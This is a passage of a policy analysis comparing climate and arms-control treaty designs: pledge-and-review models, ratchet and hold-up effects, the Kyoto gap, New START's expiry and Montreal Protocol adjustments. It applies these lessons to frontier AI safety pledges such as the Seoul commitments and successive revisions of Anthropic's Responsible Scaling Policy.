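When participation is voluntary, the less demanding procedure produces larger total cuts because it attracts more countries. Each pledge stays at 2 only because of the cost curve Harstad chose. With other curves, pledges could rise or fall, but more countries would still join.

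The number of countries is limited, however, and some are committed enough to take part under either procedure. Joint bargaining is therefore better when there are few countries in total or many committed ones. Harstad illustrates this by assuming that 195 participants reflect a free choice, which implies a weight of about 1/97. The committed countries would then prefer the Paris procedure if there were 28 or fewer of them, and Kyoto's if there were 37, the number with targets under Kyoto by his count. These figures show how the model works but don't test it, because Harstad derived the weight from the participation he wanted to explain.

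The model also gives a reason for the Paris Agreement's weak enforcement. A country that has promised little gains little by breaking its promise, so the fear of losing other countries' cooperation may be enough to make it comply.

Eichner and Schopf (2021) reached a less favourable result in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*. They also found that the Paris procedure attracts a large coalition and the Kyoto procedure a small one, but in a large set of the economies they modelled, the Kyoto procedure was still better for everyone.

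In Harstad's model, pledges can rise from one round to the next because countries have invested in the meantime and can cut emissions more cheaply. Another round does not by itself make governments care more about each other's interests. Pledges probably rise more slowly when they depend only on falling costs than when governments also learn to trust each other.

### Grading pledges in the laboratory

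In standard theory, a review without penalties should not change what anyone does. Barrett (2015) called it "cheap talk" shortly before the Paris conference, but he noted that people in earlier experiments had responded to approval and disapproval even without a penalty. He and Astrid Dannenberg, another economist, then tested a review process on 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

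*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes a game for groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, so a group had 100 chips. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20, which represented a climate catastrophe. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The instructions did not mention climate change.

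The group's interest conflicted with the individual's. Once a group had passed 50 chips, each additional red chip cut the risk by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, each player gained €0.45, so the group gained €2.25 from a chip that cost its contributor €1. Each player ended up with €24, including a fixed fund of €19, if everyone contributed everything, and €14.50 if everyone kept everything.

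Players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages, seeing everybody's choices after each stage. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Everyone saw the average grades, which did not affect payoffs.

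| When players graded each other | Proposed group target, compared with no review | Contributions, compared with no review | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pledges | 13 chips higher | No significant difference | 2.1 |
| Between the two contribution stages | 6 chips higher, not significant | No significant difference | 3.3 |
| After all contributions | 13 chips higher | 19% higher, borderline | 3.6 |

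Review affected players' pledges more clearly than their contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with review, though some of the differences were only weakly significant. Contributions rose noticeably only when the grades came at the end, and that result fell just short of the usual statistical standards (P = 0.112). If real, the gain would still be useful, since average contributions rose from about 58 chips to 69 and the risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%.

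Barrett and Dannenberg also traced how the effect worked. Review led players to propose higher targets, higher targets went with higher pledges, and players who saw high pledges expected the others to give more. Those who expected more gave more. Review had no direct effect on contributions. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot.

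When players graded pledges before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades for bigger promises. When they graded at the end, a player who had promised more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount after promising less. An early review of NDCs could likewise reward governments for announcing a high number.

Free-riders were the main reason some groups contributed little. In the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one player gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 such players, and the other members of these groups responded by giving less in the second stage.

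Five students playing for a few euros are in a very different position from 194 governments. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the differences mostly make cooperation harder for governments, because there are more of them and their pledges are difficult to compare. The game ended after one round of pledges, so it tested review but not whether pledges rise over repeated rounds. Players also graded one another individually, which the global stocktake may not do. The closest Paris equivalent is the session in which governments question each other about their national reports. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm and recommended combining it with other measures, such as agreements on particular gases and sectors.

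### Simulating the cycle over many rounds

Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), did study repeated rounds, using a computer simulation. Their agent-based model, in which many simulated actors follow set rules and react to one another, has 161 countries and the EU. Every five years each of them makes a pledge. It starts from the effort implied by its first NDC and adds a response to the others:

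new pledge = initial willingness + reciprocity × (others' promises + others' recent cuts)/2

Reciprocity ranges from 0, for a country that ignores the others, to 1, for one that fully matches them. Countries discount each other's promises based on past compliance and how much they trust the expert reviews. They discount each other's past cuts based on how much they trust the stocktake.

Willingness to match other countries' cuts is of little use without trust in their reports. Suppose two identical countries would each cut emissions by 5 points per round on their own, and both always keep their word. If each matches half of the other's cuts and fully believes the other's reports, their pledges settle at 10 points. If each matches nine-tenths, still with full trust, they reach 50. But if each matches nine-tenths and believes only half of what the other reports, they settle at about 9.

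The researchers ran 1,054,152 combinations of assumptions, and only 3,295 (0.3%) kept emissions within even the more generous estimate of what a 2°C limit allows. That share shows that many conditions must be met at once, but it is not a probability, because the researchers gave equal weight to every value they tried and nobody knows which values are realistic. With every setting in the middle of its range, global emissions rose throughout the century. Ambition grew from round to round only when countries responded strongly to each other, and in every run that met the limit, countries kept their promises at least 80% of the time on average.

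Confidence in the stocktake mattered much less. Some runs succeeded without any, provided other conditions were favourable. In this model, the review of individual countries builds more trust than the collective assessment does, because governments can use it to judge whose promises to believe.

The simulation also tested progression as a strict rule that no country may pledge less than before. When the United States stayed in the agreement, the rule raised the share of successful runs from 0.47% to 0.64%. It helped most when some countries would otherwise have lowered their pledges, and had little effect when all countries wanted to do more anyway.

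Strong reciprocity makes the cycle vulnerable to the loss of a large member. If the United States stayed away for two presidential terms, the successful share fell to 0.12% with the rule and 0.08% without it. In a run with very high reciprocity, a ten-year delay in US cuts eventually delayed zero global emissions by about a decade. From around 2040, in the more optimistic scenarios, the US withdrawal did more damage by weakening other countries' pledges than through US emissions.

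These results are probably too optimistic in one respect. The researchers assume that a country never responds to other countries' cuts by doing less, although many economic models predict that it will. Their simulated governments also react to the past without planning ahead. They accept the progression rule when it applies but don't lower an early pledge in anticipation of it.

### Holding back to keep the next target low

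Economists were writing about a "ratchet effect" long before diplomats used the word "ratchet" for a way to raise pledges. The effect is that people do less now if they expect their results to become the minimum required later. In centrally planned economies, a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher one the following year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed the manager's choice as a trade-off between the reward for doing well now and the burden of tougher targets later. A manager who could produce 120 tonnes might stop at 102, which would earn this year's bonus without making 120 the next target.

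The problem depends on hidden information, because the manager would gain nothing by hiding what the factory could do if the planner already knew it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole took up this point in 1985 in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe the more general difficulty that whoever is free to set the later terms can use what the other side has revealed. A planner could avoid this by promising not to raise the target, but would then have to keep the promise after seeing how much the factory could produce.

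Under the Paris Agreement, governments set their own targets, but progression has a similar effect. Suppose a pledge to cut emissions by *q* costs a country *q*²/100 in each round, and each new pledge must be 5 higher than the last. Its government is choosing between opening pledges of 20 and 30.

| Round | Pledge and cost, opening at 20 | Pledge and cost, opening at 30 | Extra cost of the higher opening |
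|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, costing 4 | 30, costing 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 25, costing 6.25 | 35, costing 12.25 | 6 |
| 3 | 30, costing 9 | 40, costing 16 | 7 |

Opening at 30 instead of 20 costs 5 more now and 6 more next round, and the difference keeps growing. If praise at home and abroad for the bolder pledge is worth 8 to the government, it will choose 30 as long as it can go back to 25 later. Under the progression rule, which stops pledges from falling, the bolder opening costs 11 more over the first two rounds, so a government that looks that far ahead will lower its first pledge to 20.

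This effect is weaker when governments don't look far ahead. A minister who expects to leave office before the next round may count only the extra 5 and receive praise for it. Falling costs also weaken the effect, since the higher pledges may turn out cheaper than they look today.

Unlike the factory manager's rule, the Paris progression rule applies to what a government promised, so a country that pledges 20 and achieves 30 needs to promise only 25 next time. This gives it a reason to pledge cautiously but less reason to limit the cuts themselves. It still has some reason to limit them, because expert reviews publish what each country achieved, and other governments can cite those results when they ask for its highest possible ambition. A government that had promised to test frontier AI models could also pledge cautiously, promising to test five a year when it had the staff for eight so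 that it could easily raise its pledge in the next round.

There is good laboratory evidence that people behave like this. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment on firms and workers, but they almost vanished when there was competition in the labour market. A government has no rival climate treaty to join if this one is too demanding, so its situation is closer to the experiment without competition. Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

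### Investing less before a renegotiation

A government can also weaken the next round of pledges by investing too little beforehand. Once a country has built wind farms and a stronger grid, it can cut emissions more cheaply, and the other parties will expect more from it. A country that foresees this invests less, because it would pay for the investment while much of the benefit went to others through its higher pledge. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the other side can demand a share of the gains after the investor has spent the money. Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012) examines how negotiation and renegotiation affect climate investment, and the hold-up problem is also central to his later comparison of Kyoto and Paris.

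In the later model, a pledge encourages investment at first because the country has several years to benefit from cheaper cuts. The extra investment shrinks as the next negotiation approaches, and in the final period before new pledges, a country invests exactly as much as it would with no treaty. Each extra unit of capacity would lead to one more unit of cuts under the next agreement, and with *n* countries the investor would receive only 1/*n* of the benefit.

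Frequent rounds keep pledges current as technology improves, but they give countries less reason to invest because the next renegotiation is always close. Harstad finds that the best pledge length is the same under Kyoto's procedure and Paris's, and notes that Kyoto's first commitment period and the Paris pledge cycle are both five years. His model doesn't show that five years is best, since the best length depends on costs and on how much countries value the future.

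In theory, the parties could avoid the problem by agreeing once on a path of rising cuts that continues indefinitely. Countries could then invest without worrying about a renegotiation. But this works only if they can predict what they will need. They can't do that when the subject is changing fast, so a treaty on such a subject needs later rounds.

The result also changes if companies make the investments. A single company is too small to affect what its country will have to pledge, so it has no reason to invest less for fear of raising that pledge. If it expects tighter limits, it has a reason to build more clean capacity. Harstad finds that very short commitment periods then work best. But governments can bring back the hold-up problem by taxing or subsidising those investments to suit their own bargaining position. With AI, the problem would probably affect public testing institutes more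 than company laboratories, because other countries might ask a government that paid for a large institute to do more of the testing.

### Which predictions fit the climate record

In Harstad's model, participation is wide and pledges are modest, which fits the record well. He designed the model to explain the differences between Kyoto and Paris, so its fit with 2015 is weak evidence for it, but the 2025 round came later and looks much the same. His point about enforcement also has some support, since the targets would take governments as a group little further than their existing policies. However, the model leaves out elections and cannot explain why the United States left an agreement that required so little of it.

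The laboratory results match the Paris record only in part. As in the experiment, the parties found it easier to agree on a demanding collective goal than to act on it. But review raised the students' individual pledges, while the stocktake barely raised those of governments, perhaps because it does not grade individual countries. The students also fell well short of their pledges, while governments have come closer to meeting theirs, probably because they promised less.

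Pledges did not accelerate after Paris, although they would have if governments matched each other as strongly as in the successful simulations. The remaining parties also have not clearly lowered their pledges since the United States began to leave in 2025. Weak reciprocity would explain both, since governments that take little notice of each other's promises are unlikely to change their own much in response. It is too early to be confident that the withdrawal won't lower other countries' pledges, because in the simulation a withdrawal takes many years to have its full effect.

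Hale's account explains the growth of clean energy better than any theory based on bargaining. It explains the pledges less well, since it implies that they should have risen faster as costs fell. Some governments may have left cheap emissions cuts out of their NDCs.

Some countries set targets that allow more emissions than their current policies are likely to produce. This would be consistent with the ratchet effect, but a government might also set an easy target because it is cautious or wants to announce later that it has beaten it. In almost a quarter of the countries covered by NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies*, governments instead raised their targets without adopting enough policies to meet them. A government worried about being held to its promises does not usually promise more than it has planned for, so the ratchet effect is more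 plausible for countries that take their targets seriously than for those that expect to miss them.

The evidence is weakest for the hold-up problem. Renewable energy kept setting records in the years before the 2025 pledges were due, although Harstad's basic model predicts that the extra investment should fade in that period. Private companies build many of the wind and solar farms, and governments that support them often want cheaper power or less imported fuel, so few of these decision-makers have much reason to think about the next NDC.

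## When a treaty's term runs out: expiry and renegotiation compared with the ratchet

The Kyoto Protocol's first emission targets ended in 2012, and New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, ended in February 2026. In both cases, no successor was in force at the time.

### Kyoto's eight-year gap

Kyoto's first targets covered 2008 to 2012, but the Protocol itself had no end date. Bodansky (2011), in *W[h]ither the Kyoto Protocol?*, predicted that without new targets it would survive as a "largely empty shell".

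The parties had started negotiating the next targets in 2005, so they had plenty of time, but no country with a target would accept another one alone. The EU wanted the United States and China to take on commitments too. The United States would accept a legal agreement only if it applied with equal force to China and India, and China seemed unwilling to accept any legal limit on its emissions.

Ratification made the delay worse. New targets required an amendment to the Protocol, which would enter into force 90 days after three-quarters of the parties had accepted it. UNFCCC's *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap* (2010) calculated that for new targets to start on 1 January 2013, the UN would need 143 acceptances by 3 October 2012. The parties did not adopt the Doha Amendment, which contained the new targets, until 8 December 2012.

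The Doha amendment set targets for 37 countries for 2013 to 2020. In its table, published in the UNFCCC's report of the session, the entries for Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Russia are blank. New Zealand took a target under the parent convention instead. Some of the new targets resulted less from bargaining than the first ones had. Australia and Norway, for example, noted that theirs were consistent with 2020 targets they had already announced.

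To cover the gap, the parties agreed that a country could apply the amendment provisionally, and that the others would carry out their commitments in line with their own national law. The 37 countries therefore had targets from the start of 2013, though for years these were not treaty law in the ordinary sense.

By 2020 the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol needed 144 acceptances. Only 37 countries had targets under it, so at least 107 acceptances had to come from countries without one, whose governments had little reason to hurry. IISD, a research institute, lists 15 countries that accepted it between August 2019 and October 2020, none of which had a target. According to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020), Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline. The amendment entered into force 90 days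 later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. It applied only to the parties that had accepted it, according to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020).

The delay seems to have had little effect on emissions. According to AirClim, an environmental group, the EU, the UK, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a few smaller countries together emitted 74.2% of their baseline emissions, averaged over the eight years, against a limit of 81.1%. Norway emitted about as much as in its baseline year, against a limit of 84%, but the rules allowed countries to make up the difference by paying for cuts elsewhere. However, the governments least willing to cut had already declined a target, so these figures do not show how a reluctant country behaves during such a delay.

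The Doha decision also contained a small ratchet. Each country with a target had to revisit it by 2014 and could tighten it, and ministers were to discuss the results at a round table. This process appears to have changed nothing for the EU, Norway or Switzerland, since AirClim's comparison still uses their 2012 figures. The parties to the Paris Agreement got a similar result when they asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets early.

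The gap did more harm to the rules that depended on the targets. The secretariat warned in 2010 that Kyoto's penalty, a deduction from a country's next allowance, could not take effect until a new commitment period began. It also doubted that developed countries would still have to maintain national systems for estimating their emissions, though Bodansky thought this duty did not depend on the targets. A treaty with expiring limits could avoid this disagreement by stating which reporting duties continue after the limits expire.

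### The end of New START

New START entered into force in February 2011 as the successor to a 1991 treaty. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning nuclear weapons ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021.

Each side could check the other's numbers. According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, handled disputes and decided by consensus.

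Most of this had stopped well before the treaty ended. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security treaties as models for AI agreements, describes how it broke down. The two sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia halted them in August 2022. The commission had not met since October 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the regular data exchanges also stopped that year.

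Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but neither could confirm the other's numbers through inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. On-site inspections would have given the United States a better chance of finding out whether it had.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Axios reported that day that officials had discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. Russia confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not.

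Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In August, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said the two countries were not discussing the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). At the end of September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

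On 19 November the US, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the US and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may make it a little easier for the talks to progress.

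The expiry also removed the legal basis for restarting inspections and data exchanges. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, warns that without this information or the commission as a channel for talks, each side may plan for the worst case. After Kyoto's targets ended, its parties still had a treaty, a secretariat and a yearly meeting, whereas the United States and Russia would have to negotiate new arrangements.

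### How the two designs compare

| | Kyoto's targets | New START | Paris pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| If talks fail | Targets end; the treaty and its institutions remain | Limits, inspections and the joint commission all end | Existing pledges and the review cycle continue |
| Ratification of new numbers | Required from three-quarters of the parties | Required from both countries | Not required |
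| Who can block new numbers | A country can refuse its own target; a quarter of the parties can delay them all by not ratifying | Either country | Nobody, since each party submits its own |
| Pressure from the deadline | High for parties that want the targets to continue | High only for a side that fears a lapse | Low, because the old pledge stays in force |
| Legal force | Binding targets, with a penalty for missing them | Binding limits, with inspections | Binding procedures and a duty of effort, but targets not binding |
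| Leaving | One year's notice, or declining the next target | Three months' notice, or waiting for the end date | One year's notice |

A fixed-term agreement may be harder to leave in practice than it looks in the last row, since a state that wants to leave early still has to announce it. But once the term ends, the state can leave without breaking a promise or giving a reason. Canada withdrew from Kyoto, whereas Japan and Russia declined a second target and remained parties.

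A party to the Paris Agreement that no longer wants to cut emissions can submit a weak pledge instead of leaving, which at least keeps it in the reporting system.

### What an end date can achieve

An end date can make governments decide something they would otherwise postpone. The 1991 arms treaty ended in December 2009, and the two sides signed New START four months later. Their inspectors did not resume work until 2011, so there was a gap then as well, but both governments wanted a new treaty and finished one fairly quickly.

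The end of Kyoto's first targets also helped produce the Paris Agreement. China and India wanted rich countries to keep their binding targets, and the EU said it would accept a second period only within a wider framework that included the other big emitters. In Durban in December 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement by 2015, to take effect from 2020, and a year later the EU took on its second target. If Kyoto's targets had continued automatically, the EU would have had much less to bargain with.

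The same tactic did not work for the United States with New START. The United States wanted China to accept limits, but China was not a party and lost no protection when the treaty ended. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and this gap gives China little reason to accept a cap. Russia wanted the limits to continue but could not add China to the treaty. An end date gives a government leverage only over countries that would lose something if the treaty lapsed and can provide what the government wants.

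A limited term can also make it easier for a wary state to join. Suppose a treaty limits two rivals' weapons. One rival gains 5 a year from the treaty while a third country stays weak, but loses 15 a year if that country builds up its forces. Its government expects no build-up in the next ten years and puts the chance at 50% for the ten years after. A ten-year treaty is worth 50 to it. A twenty-year treaty is worth nothing, because the expected loss of 50 in the second decade (0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 150) cancels the gain in the first. The government would sign the shorter treaty but has no reason to sign the longer one. A withdrawal clause would offer some of the same protection, but a government usually loses more goodwill by openly withdrawing from a treaty in force than by letting one expire.

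Fixed-term agreements have also included commitments much firmer than those in most NDCs. New START set the same limit for both sides and included a way to check it. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that all 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference through the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, such as buying emission units from other countries. The collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc made compliance much easier for some of the others.

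These terms resulted mostly from bargaining rather than from the expiry date, because a permanent treaty can also contain equal limits and inspections. But governments are probably more willing to accept strict terms that have an end date. A state that sets its own pledge gets similar protection by promising less, which is worse for the other parties than an end date.

### Whether a ratchet is smoother

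The Paris Agreement has so far avoided a gap like either of these. No parliament had to ratify the new 2025 pledges, and every NDC stayed in force when the overall deal failed in Antalya.

This continuity has not made the pledges much stronger. Kyoto's participants, by contrast, cut their emissions by more than their targets required over eight years when those targets were not formally in force. If a government is willing to cut emissions, its own laws and energy prices may matter more than the legal status of its climate target.

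The ratchet has a better record on participation than expiry and renegotiation. Kyoto's second period set no binding targets for the United States, China, India, Japan or Russia. For a global problem like climate change, non-binding targets for nearly every country may be worth more than binding ones for 37.

A gap is more dangerous when parties can exploit it quickly. A country released from its climate target cannot double its emissions in a month, and would have no reason to. Deployed nuclear forces can grow faster. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiations on New START, told senators in February that Russia could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles if the United States abandoned the limits and began to expand its own deployed force. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because a developer that no longer has to test its models could release an untested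 one within weeks.

If a lapse could do this much damage, parties could agree in advance that the old limits and inspections continue until they adopt new ones. This would prevent a gap but also remove some of the pressure to negotiate, and a state that liked the old terms could delay the talks indefinitely. Limiting the continuation to, say, two years would restore part of the pressure, though it would not save the treaty if one side wanted it to end.

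A permanent treaty can also end. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, but the United States left it in 2019. Frequent renewal has drawbacks too, including the hold-up problem, in which countries invest less because they expect a renegotiation.

### Tightening a treaty without ratifying it again

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can update its binding limits without a new treaty or self-set pledges. They can tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers through a decision called an adjustment. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no country has to ratify it.

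The current rule, in UNEP's *Article 2*, starts from scientific and technical assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they have exhausted every effort and still disagree, they can adopt the adjustment by a vote that meets three conditions:

- two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it
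- a majority of the developing countries voting support it
- a majority of the other countries voting support it.

Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. The proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. If 95 developing and 15 developed countries support it, it fails despite its 110 votes because most developed countries oppose it.

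Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a decision. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this rule with the two separate majorities, according to UNEP. The change gave developing countries, which consumed little at the time, the power to block an adjustment as a group.

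An adjustment normally enters into force six months after the UN formally notifies the parties. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) records adjustments that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995, most of which took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996. This took eight months, compared with eight years for the Doha Amendment.

One of the most ambitious adjustments came in 2007, when the parties agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) faster. These gases, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, had replaced more harmful ones but still damaged the ozone layer. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* set the new schedule for cutting their production and consumption.

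| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75% | – |
| 2013 | – | Freeze at the average of 2009 and 2010 levels |
| 2015 | 90% | 10% |
| 2020 | Phase-out, with 0.5% allowed for servicing equipment until 2030 | 35% |
| 2025 | – | 67.5% |
| 2030 | – | Phase-out, with an average of 2.5% a year allowed for servicing until 2040 |

Developing countries had ten more years than developed ones, and the parties agreed that the treaty's fund would have enough money to meet all agreed extra costs of complying with the faster schedule. This made it much easier for developing countries to accept binding cuts. A similar arrangement is harder to reach in climate policy, where the costs are far larger and affect almost every industry.

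The parties to the Montreal Protocol do not adjust its controls on a fixed cycle. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. Five took place between 1990 and 1999, when the parties were learning quickly about ozone damage and substitutes, and the other two took place in 2007 and 2018. A treaty on frontier AI might need an even less regular schedule, because evidence of a new danger could appear a few months after a review.

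Parties can use the procedure only to change the controls on chemicals the treaty already lists. They need an ordinary amendment, with ratification, to add new ones. At their 1997 meeting they adopted several adjustments and a separate amendment. An AI treaty with the same division could let its parties lower a computing-power threshold by adjustment but require them to ratify any extension to a kind of system that the original text did not cover.

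Countries would also find voting harder to accept for AI. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on rules for their own companies. Drafters could require the consent of every state that hosts a frontier developer, but this would give each of those states a veto. The adjustments would still have the considerable advantage of avoiding the wait for ratification. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) urges governments to start drafting binding AI rules before the risks become concrete, so that they have a text ready. But a finished text can still take years to enter into force, as the Doha Amendment did.

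In 2010, the Kyoto parties foresaw the gap and considered a Montreal-style procedure. The secretariat told them it would not help in time, because changing the amendment rule was itself an amendment and needed acceptance from three-quarters of the parties. The new rule would then have applied only to countries that accepted it, so the parties could have been split between two procedures. The Montreal negotiators had avoided this problem by putting the adjustment rule in the original treaty, which every party accepted when it joined.

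## Which parts of a pledge cycle AI governance already has

Since 2023, companies, governments and the UN have set up rough equivalents of most stages of a ratchet cycle: pledges, reports, scientific assessments and political meetings. Governments have no treaty on frontier AI to adjust or renew, and different bodies run these stages on different timetables. The most detailed pledges come from companies rather than states.

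### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, unless it already had one. Such a framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The companies also agreed to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

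Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks and said formal regulation would later have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

More companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an undated index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That leaves 12 of the 20 with the kind of framework they had promised.

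By comparison, 167 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted a new NDC by November 2026. The six companies that fell short of the Seoul commitments include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI). The Paris Agreement's compliance committee writes to governments that miss the deadline, but no committee does this for companies.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, notes that laws in California and New York and the EU's rules have started to require some developers to publish a framework. Part of the Seoul pledge became a legal minimum in some large markets within two years. These laws can make a company publish its policy, but the company still decides much of what to promise in it.

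Later summits in Paris and New Delhi did not make the Seoul promise to halt dangerous models any more specific. In Paris in February 2025, the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access to AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. In New Delhi a year later, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

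The White House obtained a separate set of promises on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

- monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
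- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor check it too
- give an independent committee of the board oversight of the whole system.

The outside audit and the board committee are useful additions to a published policy. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Mascellino's account of it mentions no level of risk at which a company has to stop. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The US government promised nothing about its own conduct, so the accord is not a national pledge like an NDC.

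### What happened to one company's pledge over nine versions

Developers revise their frameworks much more often than governments revise their NDCs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was on its ninth version by July 2026. The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, the company would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

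Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a dated list of changes, so an outsider can follow the direction of travel.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
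| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection against sophisticated insiders, under the security standard called ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; a public roadmap of safety goals | The promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A separate body of trustees can demand an outside review | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in a public report | Access to the fully unredacted report for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 employees) |

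Some of the loosening has a reasonable explanation. Anthropic found that assessments every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequency over quality. The May 2025 change is more awkward, because the company began using its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It argued that the main danger at this level came from many people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that theft by an employee would add little to the risk. That may be right, but a government that narrowed its pledge in the month the pledge took effect would be pressed to explain why.

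The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment to stop training some models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

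Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had often left it unclear whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might find it impossible to achieve the highest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND considers "currently not possible".

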